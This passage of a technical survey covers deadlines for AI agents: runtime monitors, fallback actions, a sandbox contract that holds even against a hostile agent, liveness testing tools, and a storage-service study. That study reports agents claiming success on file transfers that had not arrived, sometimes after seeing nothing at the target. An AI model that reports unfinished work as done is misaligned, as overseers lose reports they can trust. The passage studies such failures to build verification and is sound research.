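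A monitor has no such escape from a deadline in seconds, because it cannot stop time from passing. In 2013 Basin and co-authors refined Schneider's model to distinguish controllable actions, which the monitor can prevent by aborting the program, from observable actions, such as clock ticks, which it can only watch.

Suppose an agent must send a confirmation within 60 seconds of issuing a refund, and 59 seconds have passed without one. The agent has not yet broken the requirement, and any other action it proposes may be harmless. One tick later it has broken the requirement, and the monitor could not have prevented the tick. Aborting the agent at second 59 would only guarantee that it doesn't send the confirmation. So a bounded response in real time is a safety property that a monitor can check but cannot, in general, enforce by blocking actions alone.

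A monitor can avoid the problem by blocking the refund, since the agent has to send a confirmation only after it issues a refund. Few shops would accept that, but a milder rule is useful, under which the agent may not issue a new refund while an earlier one is unconfirmed. The monitor can enforce this rule by blocking alone, because the rule forbids an act instead of requiring one. The rule doesn't ensure that the confirmation is sent, but it limits the shop to one unconfirmed refund per agent, however long the agent is stuck.

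The stop requirement differs in both respects. Its trigger is a request from the operator, and the monitor can't refuse the request. But the required response is for the agent to stop, which the monitor can bring about by aborting it. A monitor that aborts the agent 25 seconds after a stop request meets a 30-second deadline, as long as the abort stops the agent and everything it started within five seconds.

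### Producing the missing act

To enforce the refund deadline, a monitor must be able to add actions as well as prevent them. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) sets out a programme for turning requirements into enforcers that insert or suppress actions. Hublet, Basin and Krstić have worked since 2022 on proactive enforcement, in which the enforcer causes a required act before time runs out. For a refund, a program outside the agent sends the confirmation. Such an act is a fallback, which something other than the agent takes when a deadline passes or is about to pass.

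A fallback has to start early enough to finish by the deadline. If a standard email can take up to ten seconds to go out and the deadline is 60 seconds, the fallback must begin by second 50, which leaves the agent 50 seconds to act.

Researchers usually want an enforcer to have soundness, which means that the resulting run meets the requirement, and transparency, which means that the enforcer leaves a run alone if it would have met the requirement anyway. These goals conflict when there is a deadline. At second 50 the monitor can't determine whether the agent will send its own confirmation at second 55. If the monitor triggers the fallback, the customer may receive two messages, but if it waits, it will be too late to meet the deadline.

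A shop can reduce this conflict by having the email service accept only one confirmation per order. The service sends whichever message arrives first and discards the other. If the fallback is sent unnecessarily, the customer then gets a less personal message, but not a duplicate. This would not help with an act that has no natural identifier, such as a phone call from a colleague.

The main fallbacks work quite differently for the two requirements.

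| Fallback | A refund is still unconfirmed | The agent is still running after a stop request |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt the agent | A reminder names the order. The agent can write a message that fits the case, but only if it is still working. | The software repeats the request. This fails if the agent is frozen or keeps ignoring it. |
| Act for the agent | A program sends a standard message from the order record. It works even if the agent has crashed. | A program cancels the agent's pending calls and withdraws its access to tools. |
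| Halt the agent | This prevents further refunds but leaves the customer uninformed. | This is the required response, though it may leave work half finished. |
| Hand over to a person | A member of staff writes to the customer and can find out what went wrong. | An operator decides how to shut the system down, probably too slowly for a 30-second deadline. |

The gentlest option is to prompt the agent, which ContrAgent already does. When a rule requires a particular tool call as the next action, ContrAgent prompts the agent to make that call as soon as the trigger occurs. A deadline is a reason to send ContrAgent's end-of-session reminder earlier, for example halfway through the window, while the agent still has time to act on it. This approach is limited, as shown by the agent that did not try again in SOPBench's healthcare tasks.

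Agent-C's method is stronger than a reminder. If the rules permit only the confirmation call, the software rejects every other call and has the model generate again until it produces the confirmation or reaches the retry limit. Blocking the other calls therefore comes close to causing the required one. The method works only while the model is generating text, so it can't help when the agent is waiting for a tool to return.

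Wang and Wei compared prompting with halting for a simulated household robot that ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Without a monitor, 40.63% of the robot's outcomes were unsafe and it completed 59.38% of its tasks. Halting the robot whenever its estimated chance of staying safe fell below 90% reduced unsafe outcomes to 2.60% and task completion to 10.42%. Adding a warning to the robot's prompt at the same threshold kept completion at 47.74% but left 14.07% of outcomes unsafe, about five times as many as with halting.

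The comparison covers household hazards in general, not missed deadlines, so it gives little indication of how often a reminder would help when a confirmation is late. One of Wang and Wei's examples does involve a deadline, since the robot must not be out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Halting the robot can be the worst choice here, because a robot halted on the front porch can't return and the stove stays on. Their remedies for this case include switching the stove off remotely, which is a way of acting for the robot, and asking a person for help.

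Handing a case over to a person creates a new obligation. "A member of staff eventually deals with the case" has no deadline, and the message may sit unread. The handover therefore needs its own deadline and a defined response if the person misses it. A shop might remind the agent at second 30, send the standard message at second 50, and open a case for staff only if the email service reports an error. If nobody handles the case by the next morning, the shop has no fallbacks left, and the monitor can only record the breach.

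### A deadline with a built-in fallback

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) makes the fallback part of the agent's contract. In its running example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros to bookings, a separate 300 euros is held as payment for the agency, and the contract expires 30 days after signing. The agency receives the 300 euros if the agent completes the job before the contract expires; otherwise the family gets them back.

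The agent works inside the Airlock, a sandbox that holds the money and controls every tool. Each tool call must come with a proof, in a form that a program can check, that the call keeps the contract's clauses at every instant. The Airlock runs the call only if the proof is correct. The clause for the deadline is:

$$(B(x) \land t \le d) \;\lor\; \ell \ne \text{ongoing}$$

Here x stands for the task's records, B for the other clauses (such as the spending limit), t for the current time, d for the deadline, and ℓ for the contract's status. While the contract is ongoing, the other clauses must hold and the deadline must not have passed. If the contract is still ongoing after d, it has been breached, and anyone can see this in the record.

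Checking the agent's proofs can't keep this clause true, because an agent that does nothing submits no calls or proofs, and d passes anyway. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore give the Airlock a control step, which it runs repeatedly without waiting for the agent. Each time, the control step reads the current state and checks whether waiting one more period could leave too little time to close the contract by d. If so, it refunds the money and marks the contract as terminated. If not, it waits and checks again.

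For example, if the control step runs once a minute and a refund can take five minutes, the control step must start closing the contract when less than six minutes remain. If it waited another minute, there could be too little time left for the refund.

Given their assumptions, Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold throughout an ongoing contract, even if the agent is hostile. They also prove that the contract can end in only three ways: it never starts, it is settled after the agent proves the job is complete, or the control step terminates it. Finally, they prove that a contract with a deadline does end.

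Under this guarantee, by day 30 either the agent has completed the job or the family has the 300 euros back. The family is not guaranteed a trip, and the refund does not undo hotel bookings that the agent has already made from the travel budget. The deadline is enforceable because the contract counts the refund as an acceptable ending, and the Airlock can produce a refund without the agent. A shop could rewrite its own requirement in the same way, so that the customer receives either the agent's confirmation or the standard one within ten minutes of each refund.

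The proofs rest on seven assumptions, none of which requires the agent to cooperate. Four of them concern the contract as the Airlock records it:

- the proof checker accepts only valid proofs;
- the description of each tool covers everything that can happen while the tool runs;
- the control step starts the contract properly and keeps its clauses;
- the Airlock follows its published procedure.

Three more conditions connect the record to the world. The record must describe the world accurately, the clauses must capture the protection the parties want, and the agent must have no way to act except through the Airlock. For example, if the payment service reports a refund that never reached the family's account, the record shows the deadline was met, but the family still doesn't have its money.

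For a deadline, the assumption about tools needs the most care. The Airlock runs tool calls and control steps one at a time, so the next control step has to wait until the current call returns. If a call to the visa office hangs for a week, no control step runs that week, and the contract may still be ongoing when its deadline passes.

The proof requirement deals with this in theory. Before the call runs, the agent must prove that the deadline clause will hold until the call ends, which it can do only if the tool's description limits how long the call may take. If the call exceeds that limit, the guarantee no longer applies. Each tool therefore needs an enforced timeout, and the payment service has to complete the refund within the time that the control step reserved for it. The guarantee holds for any agent, however slow or hostile, only if other parts of the system meet their own deadlines.

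## What do testing, verification and training gain from a deadline?

A monitor reports on one run while it happens. Before deploying an agent, its developers want to know about many runs, including whether the refund agent can get stuck and why. Like a log, a test covers only a finite run, which can't show that an "eventually" requirement was violated. A test also has to end, so whoever writes it needs a rule for when to stop waiting, and any such rule works as a deadline.

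### Giving up on a test run

*Life, Death, and the Critical Transition* (Killian, Anderson and colleagues, 2007) describes MaceMC, a tool that searches for liveness bugs in distributed systems, which are programs that run on several machines and exchange messages. One requirement in the paper is that all the machines in a network eventually form a single ring. MaceMC runs every machine inside one simulator and chooses which pending event happens next, such as a message arriving or a timer firing.

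MaceMC first tries every possible order of events to a depth of about 25 to 30 steps. From each state this search reaches, MaceMC continues with random choices for tens or hundreds of thousands of steps. If one of these random walks never reaches a state that meets the requirement, MaceMC reports a suspected hang.

The deadline is the length of the walk, which Killian and colleagues set by measurement. In sample runs of four systems, every run met its requirement within 10,000 steps, so they reasoned that a run that had not met it after 80,000 steps had almost certainly got stuck. A deadline of 50 steps would have been useless, because by then 60% of the runs of one system had met the requirement, but fewer than 1% had in two others, and none had in the fourth.

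MaceMC found 52 bugs, 31 of them by checking liveness properties, and Killian and colleagues had seen no false positives when they wrote their paper. The generous deadline adds little computation to healthy runs, because a run ends as soon as it meets the requirement. Only stuck runs continue until the deadline.

The developers could leave the deadline out of the requirement itself. For a message protocol, they wrote that eventually no message is waiting for an acknowledgement. Killian and colleagues tried to state the matching safety property but gave up partway through listing all the places where an unacknowledged message could legitimately be.

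A report that a run hung after 80,000 steps is hard to use, so MaceMC also looks for the step after which the run could no longer recover. It restarts the run from various points, tries up to a few dozen new random walks from each, and narrows down the first point from which none recovers. If walks still recover from points late in the run, the original run may have been stopped too early, and the programmer raises the limit. This separates many hangs from false alarms, which a monitor can't do because it observes each run only once. A test of the refund agent could do something similar by saving the transcript and order database at several points, then restarting the agent from each.

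### A counter called temperature

Microsoft's testing tool Coyote, and the older P#, let the developer mark states as "hot" or "cold". Microsoft's *Writing program specifications* defines a hot state as one in which the system must make progress and has not yet done so. For the shop, a refund would make the state hot and a confirmation would make it cold. The tool keeps a counter, the temperature, which rises with each hot step and returns to zero when the state turns cold. If the temperature passes a threshold, the tool reports a liveness bug. This is the counter checker for bounded response, with the threshold as k.

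According to Microsoft's guide *Find liveness bugs effectively*, the developer sets the threshold by stating N, the expected number of steps in a run, and Coyote flags any run that stays hot for more than 5N steps. The guide suggests estimating N from trial runs. When N was 200 for a sample coffee machine program, 95% of runs exceeded N. The average run took 457 steps and the longest took 1,066. When N was 1,000, 27.5% of runs exceeded it. According to the guide, some runs always will, because of bugs or unlucky timing.

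A threshold that is too low can make the results nearly worthless. In *Lasso Detection using Partial-State Caching*, Mudduluru, Deligiannis and colleagues tested a Microsoft cloud storage system that keeps three copies of each piece of data. When a machine fails, the state is hot until the system makes a replacement copy. They set the threshold at 250 steps because smaller values had given many false positives in other trials. The counter method flagged 88.95% of 10,000 runs, but in about 82% of the runs the program never reached the faulty code, so the repair was only slow. Raising the threshold to 450 still left more than 80% false positives. MaceMC, by contrast, used a threshold eight times the longest healthy run in its sample.

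A high threshold can also hide bugs if the test chooses events at random. Mudduluru and colleagues illustrate this with philosophers at a round table who each need two forks. Each picks up the left fork, finds the right one taken, puts the left one back and tries again. They can repeat this forever as long as they stay in step. A random test reports the bug only if it happens to keep them in step for the whole threshold, and the chance of that falls roughly exponentially as the threshold grows. With two philosophers and a threshold of 50 steps, the counter method did not find the bug.

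Most agents get stuck without any such coincidence. If the email service is down for good, every run hangs. Two agents that keep handing a case back to each other may be more like the philosophers.

The test must also let every component run. Microsoft's guide describes a program in which one part sends itself messages until it hears from a second part, which is ready to reply at once. If the test never runs the second part, the first loops forever, and the test reports a hang that would not happen in a real system. A test harness that never delivers the email service's replies would cause the same kind of false hang in the refund agent.

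### Patience written into the formula

In *Quickstrom* (O'Connor and Wickström, 2022), the requirement itself specifies when a test may give up. The tool, also called Quickstrom, tests web applications by generating random clicks and checking the results against temporal formulas, in which each operator has a number attached. For "eventually" with the number 5, Quickstrom examines at least five states before it gives up, and for "always" with 100, it checks at least 100. If the test has not yet produced enough states, Quickstrom performs more actions.

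A deadline largely solves the problem that Amjad and colleagues showed with their flashing light, where the provisional verdict depends on when the observer stops looking. O'Connor and Wickström illustrate the same problem with a menu that must never stay disabled forever. If the application always re-enables the menu within five states, a test with that deadline can no longer fail just because it ended while the menu was disabled.

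The number sets a minimum wait, which is weaker than a deadline. Suppose the requirement is "eventually a confirmation" with the number 5, and the test runs for 20 steps because another formula needs them. A confirmation at step 12 satisfies the requirement. Under a five-step deadline, the same run would have permanently violated the requirement at step 5. Quickstrom's reading stays closer to the original "eventually", but whether a slow run passes may depend on what else the test was checking.

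In one example, O'Connor and Wickström use Quickstrom to test a three-minute egg timer. To check that the time eventually runs out, they keep it from pressing the stop button, because repeatedly pressing start and stop could prevent the timer from ever counting down. Tests of an agent need the same precaution, since a simulated customer who keeps reopening the case can postpone the confirmation indefinitely.

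Quickstrom found faults in 20 of 43 versions of a standard to-do-list application. The specification used contained only safety properties, so the result doesn't measure how often Quickstrom raises false alarms for liveness properties. O'Connor and Wickström note that when a test is too short, it misses breaches of safety properties but reports false failures of liveness properties.

### Finding the loop instead of waiting

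If a system has finitely many states, a verifier does not have to guess how long to wait. Suppose a model of the refund process has n states in which a refund is awaiting confirmation. A run that waits longer than n steps must revisit one of those states and can then repeat the same cycle forever. So the model can hang exactly when it contains a loop made up entirely of waiting states. Computer scientists call a run that follows a path into such a loop and repeats it forever a lasso.

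Biere, Artho and Schuppan showed in 2002 how a tool that checks only safety properties can find these loops. Their method adds a second set of variables to the model to hold a copy of its state. The model may save its current state there at any moment during a wait, and the tool checks that the model never returns to the saved state without a confirmation in between. Any breach is a finite path that ends with the loop. The extra copy doubles the number of variables, which in the worst case squares the number of states. *Avoiding the Shoals*, a later paper by Xia, Cimatti and colleagues, presents an algorithm that turns a liveness check on a finite-state system into a sequence of safety checks.

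In a model with n waiting states, a deadline of n steps is equivalent to "eventually". If the model always confirms, it does so within n steps, because a longer wait would contain a loop that could repeat forever. This no longer holds if the verifier rules out some loops as unrealistic, such as one in which the email service never gets a turn. n is usually too large to be a practical deadline, because a model with thirty yes-or-no variables can have more than a billion states. Looking for the loop is usually much quicker than waiting that long.

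The method needs the complete state, which is hard to obtain from real software. For a distributed program, that state includes every process, every message in transit and perhaps parts of the operating system. Mudduluru and colleagues therefore record only a fingerprint, which consists of each machine's mode and the types of message waiting for it. When a fingerprint recurs during a wait, their tool replays the same choices ten times and reports a bug only if the system stays hot throughout.

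On the cloud storage system, this method flagged 0.02% of runs, compared with 88.95% for the counter. It took about twice as long as the counter on average across the benchmarks, and it found bugs in two programs where the counter found none. Mudduluru and colleagues found no false positives among the reports they inspected.

The replay step is essential. In 10,000 runs of one benchmark, a leader-election protocol with no bug, the tool found 60,921 apparent loops, and the replay rejected all of them.

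A loop also helps the developer more than a long trace does. In the loop from a simplified version of the storage system, the manager kept receiving its periodic reminder to repair the data and doing nothing. A late status report from the failed machine had caused the manager to record the copies as complete.

### Why an agent's state never repeats

The exact method usually doesn't work for a language-model agent, because the agent's next action depends on its transcript. The transcript contains everything the model has read and written during the run, and it grows with every step. The agent therefore never returns to an earlier state, even if it repeats the same status check 400 times.

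An operator could make the number of possible transcripts finite by cutting the transcript to a fixed length, but a window of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) from a vocabulary of 100,000 allows 10 to the power 500,000 of them. Even an exact repeat of a transcript would not prove a hang, because the model chooses its words partly at random and may do something else on the next pass.

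A tester can still use the fingerprint idea and compare only the latest tool call and its result, but replaying the loop then gives statistical evidence at best. An agent with a 20% chance of leaving the loop on each pass stays in it for ten passes about 11% of the time. The tester has to decide how many passes are enough, which again sets a deadline.

### Building a controller

Synthesis builds a program from the requirement, whereas verification checks an existing one. For the refund agent, the result could be a controller that decides at each step which actions the agent may take, so that the requirement holds whatever the agent's surroundings do. Computer scientists treat this as a game between the controller and the surroundings. With a deadline, it is a safety game, which means the controller only has to avoid positions in which a countdown has run out.

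Suppose the agent has four steps to confirm a refund, and the email service is never down for more than two steps in a row. A position in the game records the age of the refund and how long the service has been down. The solver first marks the positions in which the refund has reached age 4 without a confirmation. It then repeatedly marks every position from which the surroundings can force the game into a marked one, whatever the controller does, until it finds no more.

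The controller allows any action that avoids marked positions. If the service is up one step after the refund, the agent may do other work in that step, because even after a two-step outage the service would be working again at step 4. If the service is up at step 2 or 3, the controller must require the confirmation then, because an outage could otherwise last through step 4.

This calculation doesn't work for plain "eventually", because there is no losing position for an agent to reach, even if it puts off the confirmation forever. Without a deadline, the solver would need another calculation, nested inside the first, to make sure that the controller keeps getting closer to a confirmation.

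The drawback is that the countdown becomes part of every position, which increases the number of positions. That number grows in proportion to k if a single counter covers all open refunds, and much faster if each order has its own timer. With a deadline of 60 steps, each timer is either off or at one of 60 values, so ten orders give 61¹⁰ combinations, or about 7 × 10¹⁷. If the shop counts in units of ten steps instead, each timer has seven settings and ten orders give about 282 million combinations, but the wait is measured less precisely.

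The solution is also reliable only if its assumptions are correct. If the email service can be down for five steps, no controller can guarantee a confirmation within four.

### Reading the code for missing limits

Model checking and synthesis both need a model of the agent's surroundings, which few developers have. A static check, which reads the source code without running it, can at least find loops with nothing to end them. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents one such check, IAL-Scan. It searches for infinite agentic loops, which are paths through the code that can repeatedly trigger model calls, tool calls or other agents without an effective limit.

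IAL-Scan builds a graph of the code, including links that a developer never writes explicitly, because many agents rely on framework libraries to supply the loop from the model to a tool and back. It finds the cycles in this graph, keeps those that call something costly or make the agent's stored state grow, and checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. An exit that depends on the model, such as "continue until the model stops requesting tools", does not count as a limit.

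Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 public repositories of Python agent projects. The graph analysis produced 340 candidates, which a language model filtered to 74 reports. Two of the researchers reviewed each report by hand and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. The other six were real loops with working limits that IAL-Scan failed to trace, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

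| What could repeat without an effective limit | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|
| Retries after an error or a rejected result | 17 |
| Tool calls | 16 |
| Conversations between several agents | 14 |
| Cycles in a workflow | 9 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent | 7 |
| Agent runs, delegation and evaluation feedback | 5 |

Many of these look like ordinary error handling. In one project, a planner asks a model for a plan and tries again, without a limit, whenever it can't read the answer or something rejects the plan. In an assistant published by NVIDIA, when the model returns an empty reply, the code appends an instruction to respond with real output and calls the model again, also without a limit.

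Elsewhere, the code exits the wrong loop. One project calls a model in a loop for as long as the model requests web searches. A break command inside that loop ends only the inner loop that goes through the requested tools, so the outer loop continues. Hou and colleagues similarly warn that a cap on turns inside an agent doesn't limit an outer loop that evaluates the agent's answer and calls the agent again, because each call starts with a new allowance of turns.

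The web-search loop also affects the stop requirement. It runs inside a wrapper around the model, so to the rest of the agent's software it is a single model call that has not returned. If that software checks for stop requests only between turns, it will not read one while the loop continues.

The 47 projects are under 1% of those scanned, but this is not a reliable estimate of how common the problem is. Hou and colleagues found seven more failures by reviewing loops that two other methods had flagged and IAL-Scan had not. They checked only the 264 projects that had produced candidates, so the miss rate in the other 6,285 is unknown. The language-model filter also varies between runs, keeping 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures in three runs over the same candidates. The reviewers confirmed failures by reading code, so a confirmed case is a loop that nothing in the code reliably ends,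 not an observed endless run.

A clean result from IAL-Scan is weak evidence that the shop's requirement is met, because limiting retries does not ensure that the confirmation is sent. The code that runs after the last permitted attempt has to start a fallback.

### Learning from a finite number of attempts

Developers can also build a requirement into an agent's training. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions and receives scores, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score for a temporal requirement could be the probability that a run satisfies it. With an unbounded "eventually", this creates a problem that more computing power doesn't solve.

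Suppose the agent can send confirmations by two routes. One never works, and the other works with probability 0.0001 on each attempt. If the requirement is that a confirmation eventually goes out, the first route has a value of 0 and the second has a value of 1, because with endless attempts it is certain to succeed. But if the agent tries each route 100 times, there is a 99% chance that it sees no success on either. It then has no evidence for choosing between them, and the wrong choice has a value of 0 instead of 1.

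A million attempts would almost certainly reveal the difference in this case, but not if the chance of success were one in a trillion. For any number of attempts the developer allows, some success rates are too small to detect. Yang, Littman and Carbin proved a general version of this limit in 2022, for learners without special knowledge of their environment. Such a learner can guarantee, with high probability, near-optimal behaviour on a temporal requirement after a limited number of interactions only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies the requirement.

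The requirement "a confirmation within 100 steps" meets that condition. Under it, the route that works once in 10,000 attempts has a value of about 1%, so choosing the dead route instead lowers the value by only one percentage point. The table gives values for other success rates. Its last column uses a random deadline, explained below.

| Chance of success per step | Eventually | Within 100 steps | Deadline with a 1% chance of expiring after each step |
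|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 63.4% | 50.3% |
| 0.1 | 100% | over 99.9% | 91.7% |

The deadline also lets the developer work out how much data is enough. Suppose the agent's chance of meeting the deadline should be within five percentage points of the best possible. With a limit of 100 steps, a route with more than a 5% chance of succeeding in time must succeed at least about once in 2,000 steps. About 5,800 attempts would then give a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. A limit of 10,000 steps would require about a hundred times as many attempts, because routes that succeed much more rarely would then matter.

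Without a deadline, a developer can get a similar guarantee by knowing something about the environment. If every working route has at least a 1% chance of success on each attempt, the chance that a working route fails 459 times in a row is at most 1%. After that many failures the learner can reasonably give up on the route, so the 459 attempts serve as a deadline.

For the shop's actual requirement, the learner needs a limit on the length of the run it is judged on, as well as a deadline for each refund. Another refund may always follow, so no fixed number of steps settles whether an endless run complies. Suppose one way of working never misses a deadline and another misses one in 10,000 on average. Over an endless series of refunds, the first has a 100% chance of meeting every deadline and the second has a 0% chance, yet 100 practice refunds will usually show no difference between them.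 Over a run of 100 refunds, the chances are 100% and about 99%.

In 2017 Littman and co-authors proposed a version of temporal logic whose operators expire at random. After each step there is a small fixed chance that the deadline passes. A fixed deadline of 100 steps forces the learner to track how many steps remain, because the best action at step 99 may differ from the best action at step 2. With random expiry the chance is the same at every step, so there is nothing to count. If p is the chance of success at each step and e the chance of expiry after a failed one, the probability of success before expiry is

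$$V = \frac{p}{p + e - pe}$$

With e = 0.01, this gives the last column of the table. It is the same as multiplying the value of a success by 0.99 for every step of delay, the usual way to discount later rewards in reinforcement learning.

Either kind of deadline, fixed or random, can change which behaviour training favours. Suppose one route always delivers the confirmation at step 150, while another delivers it immediately 5% of the time and otherwise never does. Under "eventually", the reliable route has a value of 100% and the other 5%, so training favours the reliable one. A fixed limit of 100 steps reduces the reliable route's value to 0, so training would teach the agent to take the unreliable route. With a random deadline that has a 1% chance of expiring at each step, the reliable route keeps a value of about 22% and is still favoured, but a route that always takes five steps loses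 about 4% of its value for a delay that no customer would notice.

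## What happens when deadlines are applied to working agents?

So far, a confirmation has been an event that either appears in the trace or does not. With a working agent, someone has to decide which event counts as the confirmation. It could be the agent reporting that it sent the message, the email service accepting it, or the customer receiving it. These can happen minutes apart, and the first can happen without the others. Whether the agent met the deadline depends on which one the monitor checks for.

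Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) measured the effect of that choice in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*. They gave agents tasks with a 30-second deadline on a live data service and compared several ways of deciding whether an agent had finished in time.

### Thirty seconds to move a file

The service, Onedata, joins separately run storage sites into one system. When an agent asks it to copy a file to another site, the service accepts the request at once, and the data arrives later. Engineers call such services "eventually consistent", meaning that the sites come to agree but nothing limits how long that takes. The word "eventually" left the same gap in the refund requirement.

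The agents had two tasks, and the researchers wrote a condition for each that a program could check. In the placement task, an agent had to copy a file to a named site and confirm that it had arrived. The number of bytes at the site had to match the size of the file. In the deletion task, an agent had to remove a file from every site and confirm that it had done so. The file's path had to be gone, and no site could still hold any of its data.

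A separate program, the verifier, checked the condition every three seconds until 30 seconds after the task began. It ran outside the agent's session and read the service directly, so nothing the agent wrote could influence the verdict. It returned "Fulfilled" if any reading by the deadline met the condition, "Violated" if none did, and "NotDetermined" if it could not read enough to decide. The clock started before the agent's first move, so the 30 seconds had to cover its thinking as well as the transfer. A file that arrived late did not change the verdict.

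Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Llama 3.3 70B, each attempted the placement task eight times while the service was working normally, for 56 runs in total. They made another 56 runs with a 35-second delay on the transfer, which made the deadline impossible to meet, although every component still reported that it was healthy. A third set of 56 runs tested deletion without the delay. In all three sets, the researchers only recorded what happened, and the agents' prompt did not mention the deadline.

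### Who decides that the task is done

With the service working normally, 33 of the 56 placements met the deadline and 23 missed it. The researchers compared these results with four ways an operator might judge the task from less evidence: believing the agent's report, accepting the task unless a call failed or a component reported trouble, having a language model judge the transcript without seeing the state of the service, or having a program read that state once, when the agent reported.

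| Basis for the decision | Normal placement: missed deadlines accepted (of 23) | Normal placement: met deadlines not accepted (of 33) | Delayed placement: missed deadlines accepted (of 56) | Deletion: missed deadlines accepted (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 21 | 9 | 37 | 12 |
| Calls and component health | 14 | 1 | 47 | 11 |
| A model judging the transcript | 0 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
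| One reading when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The agents claimed success in 21 of the 23 placements that had missed the deadline. Monitoring calls and component health did worst under the delay, because the file was absent but nothing had failed. The transcript judge accepted almost no missed deadlines, but it also rejected 20 of the 33 placements and all 40 of the deletions that had met the deadline. A single reading of the service was nearly perfect on placements, but it accepted 9 of the 16 deletions that had missed the deadline.

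Orzechowski and colleagues call it a "false alarm" when one of these methods fails to accept a run that met the deadline. That differs from the false alarms discussed so far, in which the deadline passes although the response is on its way. Their definition counts a run as correct if it met the deadline, so the deadline itself can never raise a false alarm in their sense. Finding the other kind requires checking what happened after second 30.

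The 21 wrong reports were seldom due to a failure to look. In 20 of them the agent had read something from the service before it reported:

- in six runs it saw nothing at the target and reported success anyway;
- in five it took the service's acceptance of the transfer as proof of arrival;
- in four it read the total size of the surrounding folder and mistook that for the file;
- in five the file did arrive, but after the deadline.

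The shop's agent could easily make the second mistake, because an email service also returns "accepted" before it delivers anything. If the shop's monitor counts that response as the confirmation, it will record deadlines as met for customers who received no message.

### The same runs under other deadlines

The verifier kept recording after the 30-second deadline, so the researchers could score the same 56 normal placements against shorter and longer deadlines. They counted the files that arrived late, and another 19 never arrived. The other columns below are calculated from those counts.

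| Deadline | Arrived in time | Arrived late | Never arrived | Late arrivals as a share of all breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0 | 37 | 19 | 66% |
| 20 seconds | 15 | 22 | 19 | 54% |
| 25 seconds | 24 | 13 | 19 | 41% |
| 30 seconds | 33 | 4 | 19 | 17% |
| 35 seconds | 35 | 2 | 19 | 10% |
| 40 seconds | 36 | 1 | 19 | 5% |

The late arrivals are false alarms, and the 19 others are hangs, in which the agent either never started a valid transfer or sent the file to the wrong place, so waiting longer would not have helped. Every deadline in the table catches all 19 hangs, as the theory predicts. Moving the deadline from 10 to 40 seconds removes 36 of the 37 false alarms but delays the detection of each hang by 30 seconds.

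Half of the improvement comes between 20 and 30 seconds, when 18 files arrive. An operator who had chosen 25 seconds instead of 30 would have had 13 false alarms instead of 4. (The count of four does not quite agree with the breakdown of wrong reports, which lists five late arrivals. One run more or less changes little.)

A deadline that suits a service at its normal speed can be useless when the service slows down. In the delayed runs, no file arrived within 40 seconds, because the 35-second delay was added to the time the agent needed to start the transfer. All 56 runs would have breached every deadline in the table, whether or not the agent had done its job.

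### Holding back the report until the file arrives

In a second round of runs, the researchers used the verifier's verdict to control what happened next. A gate held back the agent's report until the verifier had returned "Fulfilled". After a missed deadline, a recovery program checked the log for the likely cause and chose a response. If the agent had not made a valid transfer in time, the program called it again with the exact target. Some models, for example, had given a site's everyday name instead of the internal identifier the service needed, and the service had accepted the call without moving any data.

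If the agent had done its part, the program only waited and checked again. If neither the agent nor the service had done its part, the program called the agent and then waited. If the evidence was unclear, it flagged the run and checked once more. Recovery could take at most three rounds and had a budget of 120 seconds, which the program checked between rounds.

When the service worked normally, all 56 placements ended in a verified completion, 27 at the first attempt and 29 after recovery. Under the delay, all 56 first attempts missed the deadline. Recovery completed 53 of them, and the other three ended with an explicit statement that the result was unverified. The gate therefore admitted 109 of the 112 runs, and later readings contradicted none of those 109, which puts the true error rate below about 3.4% with 95% confidence. All 50 deletion runs that the researchers could set up properly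 also completed, with no later contradiction.

These figures count finished runs, whether or not they met their deadlines. The first attempt keeps its "Violated" verdict in the record even after a successful recovery. Of 112 tasks, 109 were completed but only 27 met their deadlines, because no delayed run could finish on time.

In the recovery log, 13 of the 29 missed deadlines in normal service (45%) were false alarms, where another check found the file in place and the agent had nothing more to do. The share was 17% in the earlier runs with the same 30-second deadline. The researchers shared the live service with other users, and they list background load and the timing of runs among the factors that may have affected the rates.

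The reasons for missing the 30-second deadline also differed by model. Claude Sonnet 5 missed all eight of its deadlines, but in seven of those runs the work was correct but late and needed only another check. Qwen3-Coder-30B missed six, each time because of mistakes that required a second call to the agent.

Because of this difference, a recovery program that responds to every missed deadline in the same way will often respond wrongly. A program that always waited would have completed at most 40 of the 56 normal runs and 39 of the 56 delayed ones, since waiting doesn't help if the agent never started the transfer. A program that always called the agent again would have done so unnecessarily in 13 normal and 39 delayed runs. An unnecessary call wastes some money when the agent is transferring files, but in a shop it might also produce a second confirmation or a second refund.

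The system was weaker at finding the cause of a breach. In the first round, the researchers knew that the service was at fault in 55 delayed runs. The log held enough evidence to classify 37 of them, and all 37 classifications were right. In the other 18, the agent had made no valid transfer, so the slow service left no trace. For 39 breaches without an artificial delay, one or more of the researchers judged the cause without seeing the program's answer, and agreed with it in 28. A wrong classification can slow the recovery, but it can't let a false "done" through, because the gate depends only on the observed condition.

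The gate added little overhead. It raised model charges by 5% to 17% for the two Claude models, which the researchers paid for by use. The verifier needed about 0.2 seconds of processor time per contract per minute, so 100 open contracts took up about a third of one processor core. The researchers measured recovery activity by counting checks, agent calls and retries instead of elapsed time, so operators cannot tell from it how much longer users waited.

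The gate guarantees only that its condition holds. For example, a file of the right size with the wrong contents would pass the placement check. The study also covers only one service, two tasks and one kind of fault, with eight runs per model in each experimental condition.

### Time limits in agent benchmarks

Benchmarks, which are standard collections of automatically graded tasks, provide evidence from many more runs. Many give the agent a fixed amount of time per task. This limit is a run cap, but it also works as a deadline on finishing the task, because the only obligation in a benchmark task begins when the run begins. A timeout is a false alarm if the agent would have finished correctly with more time.

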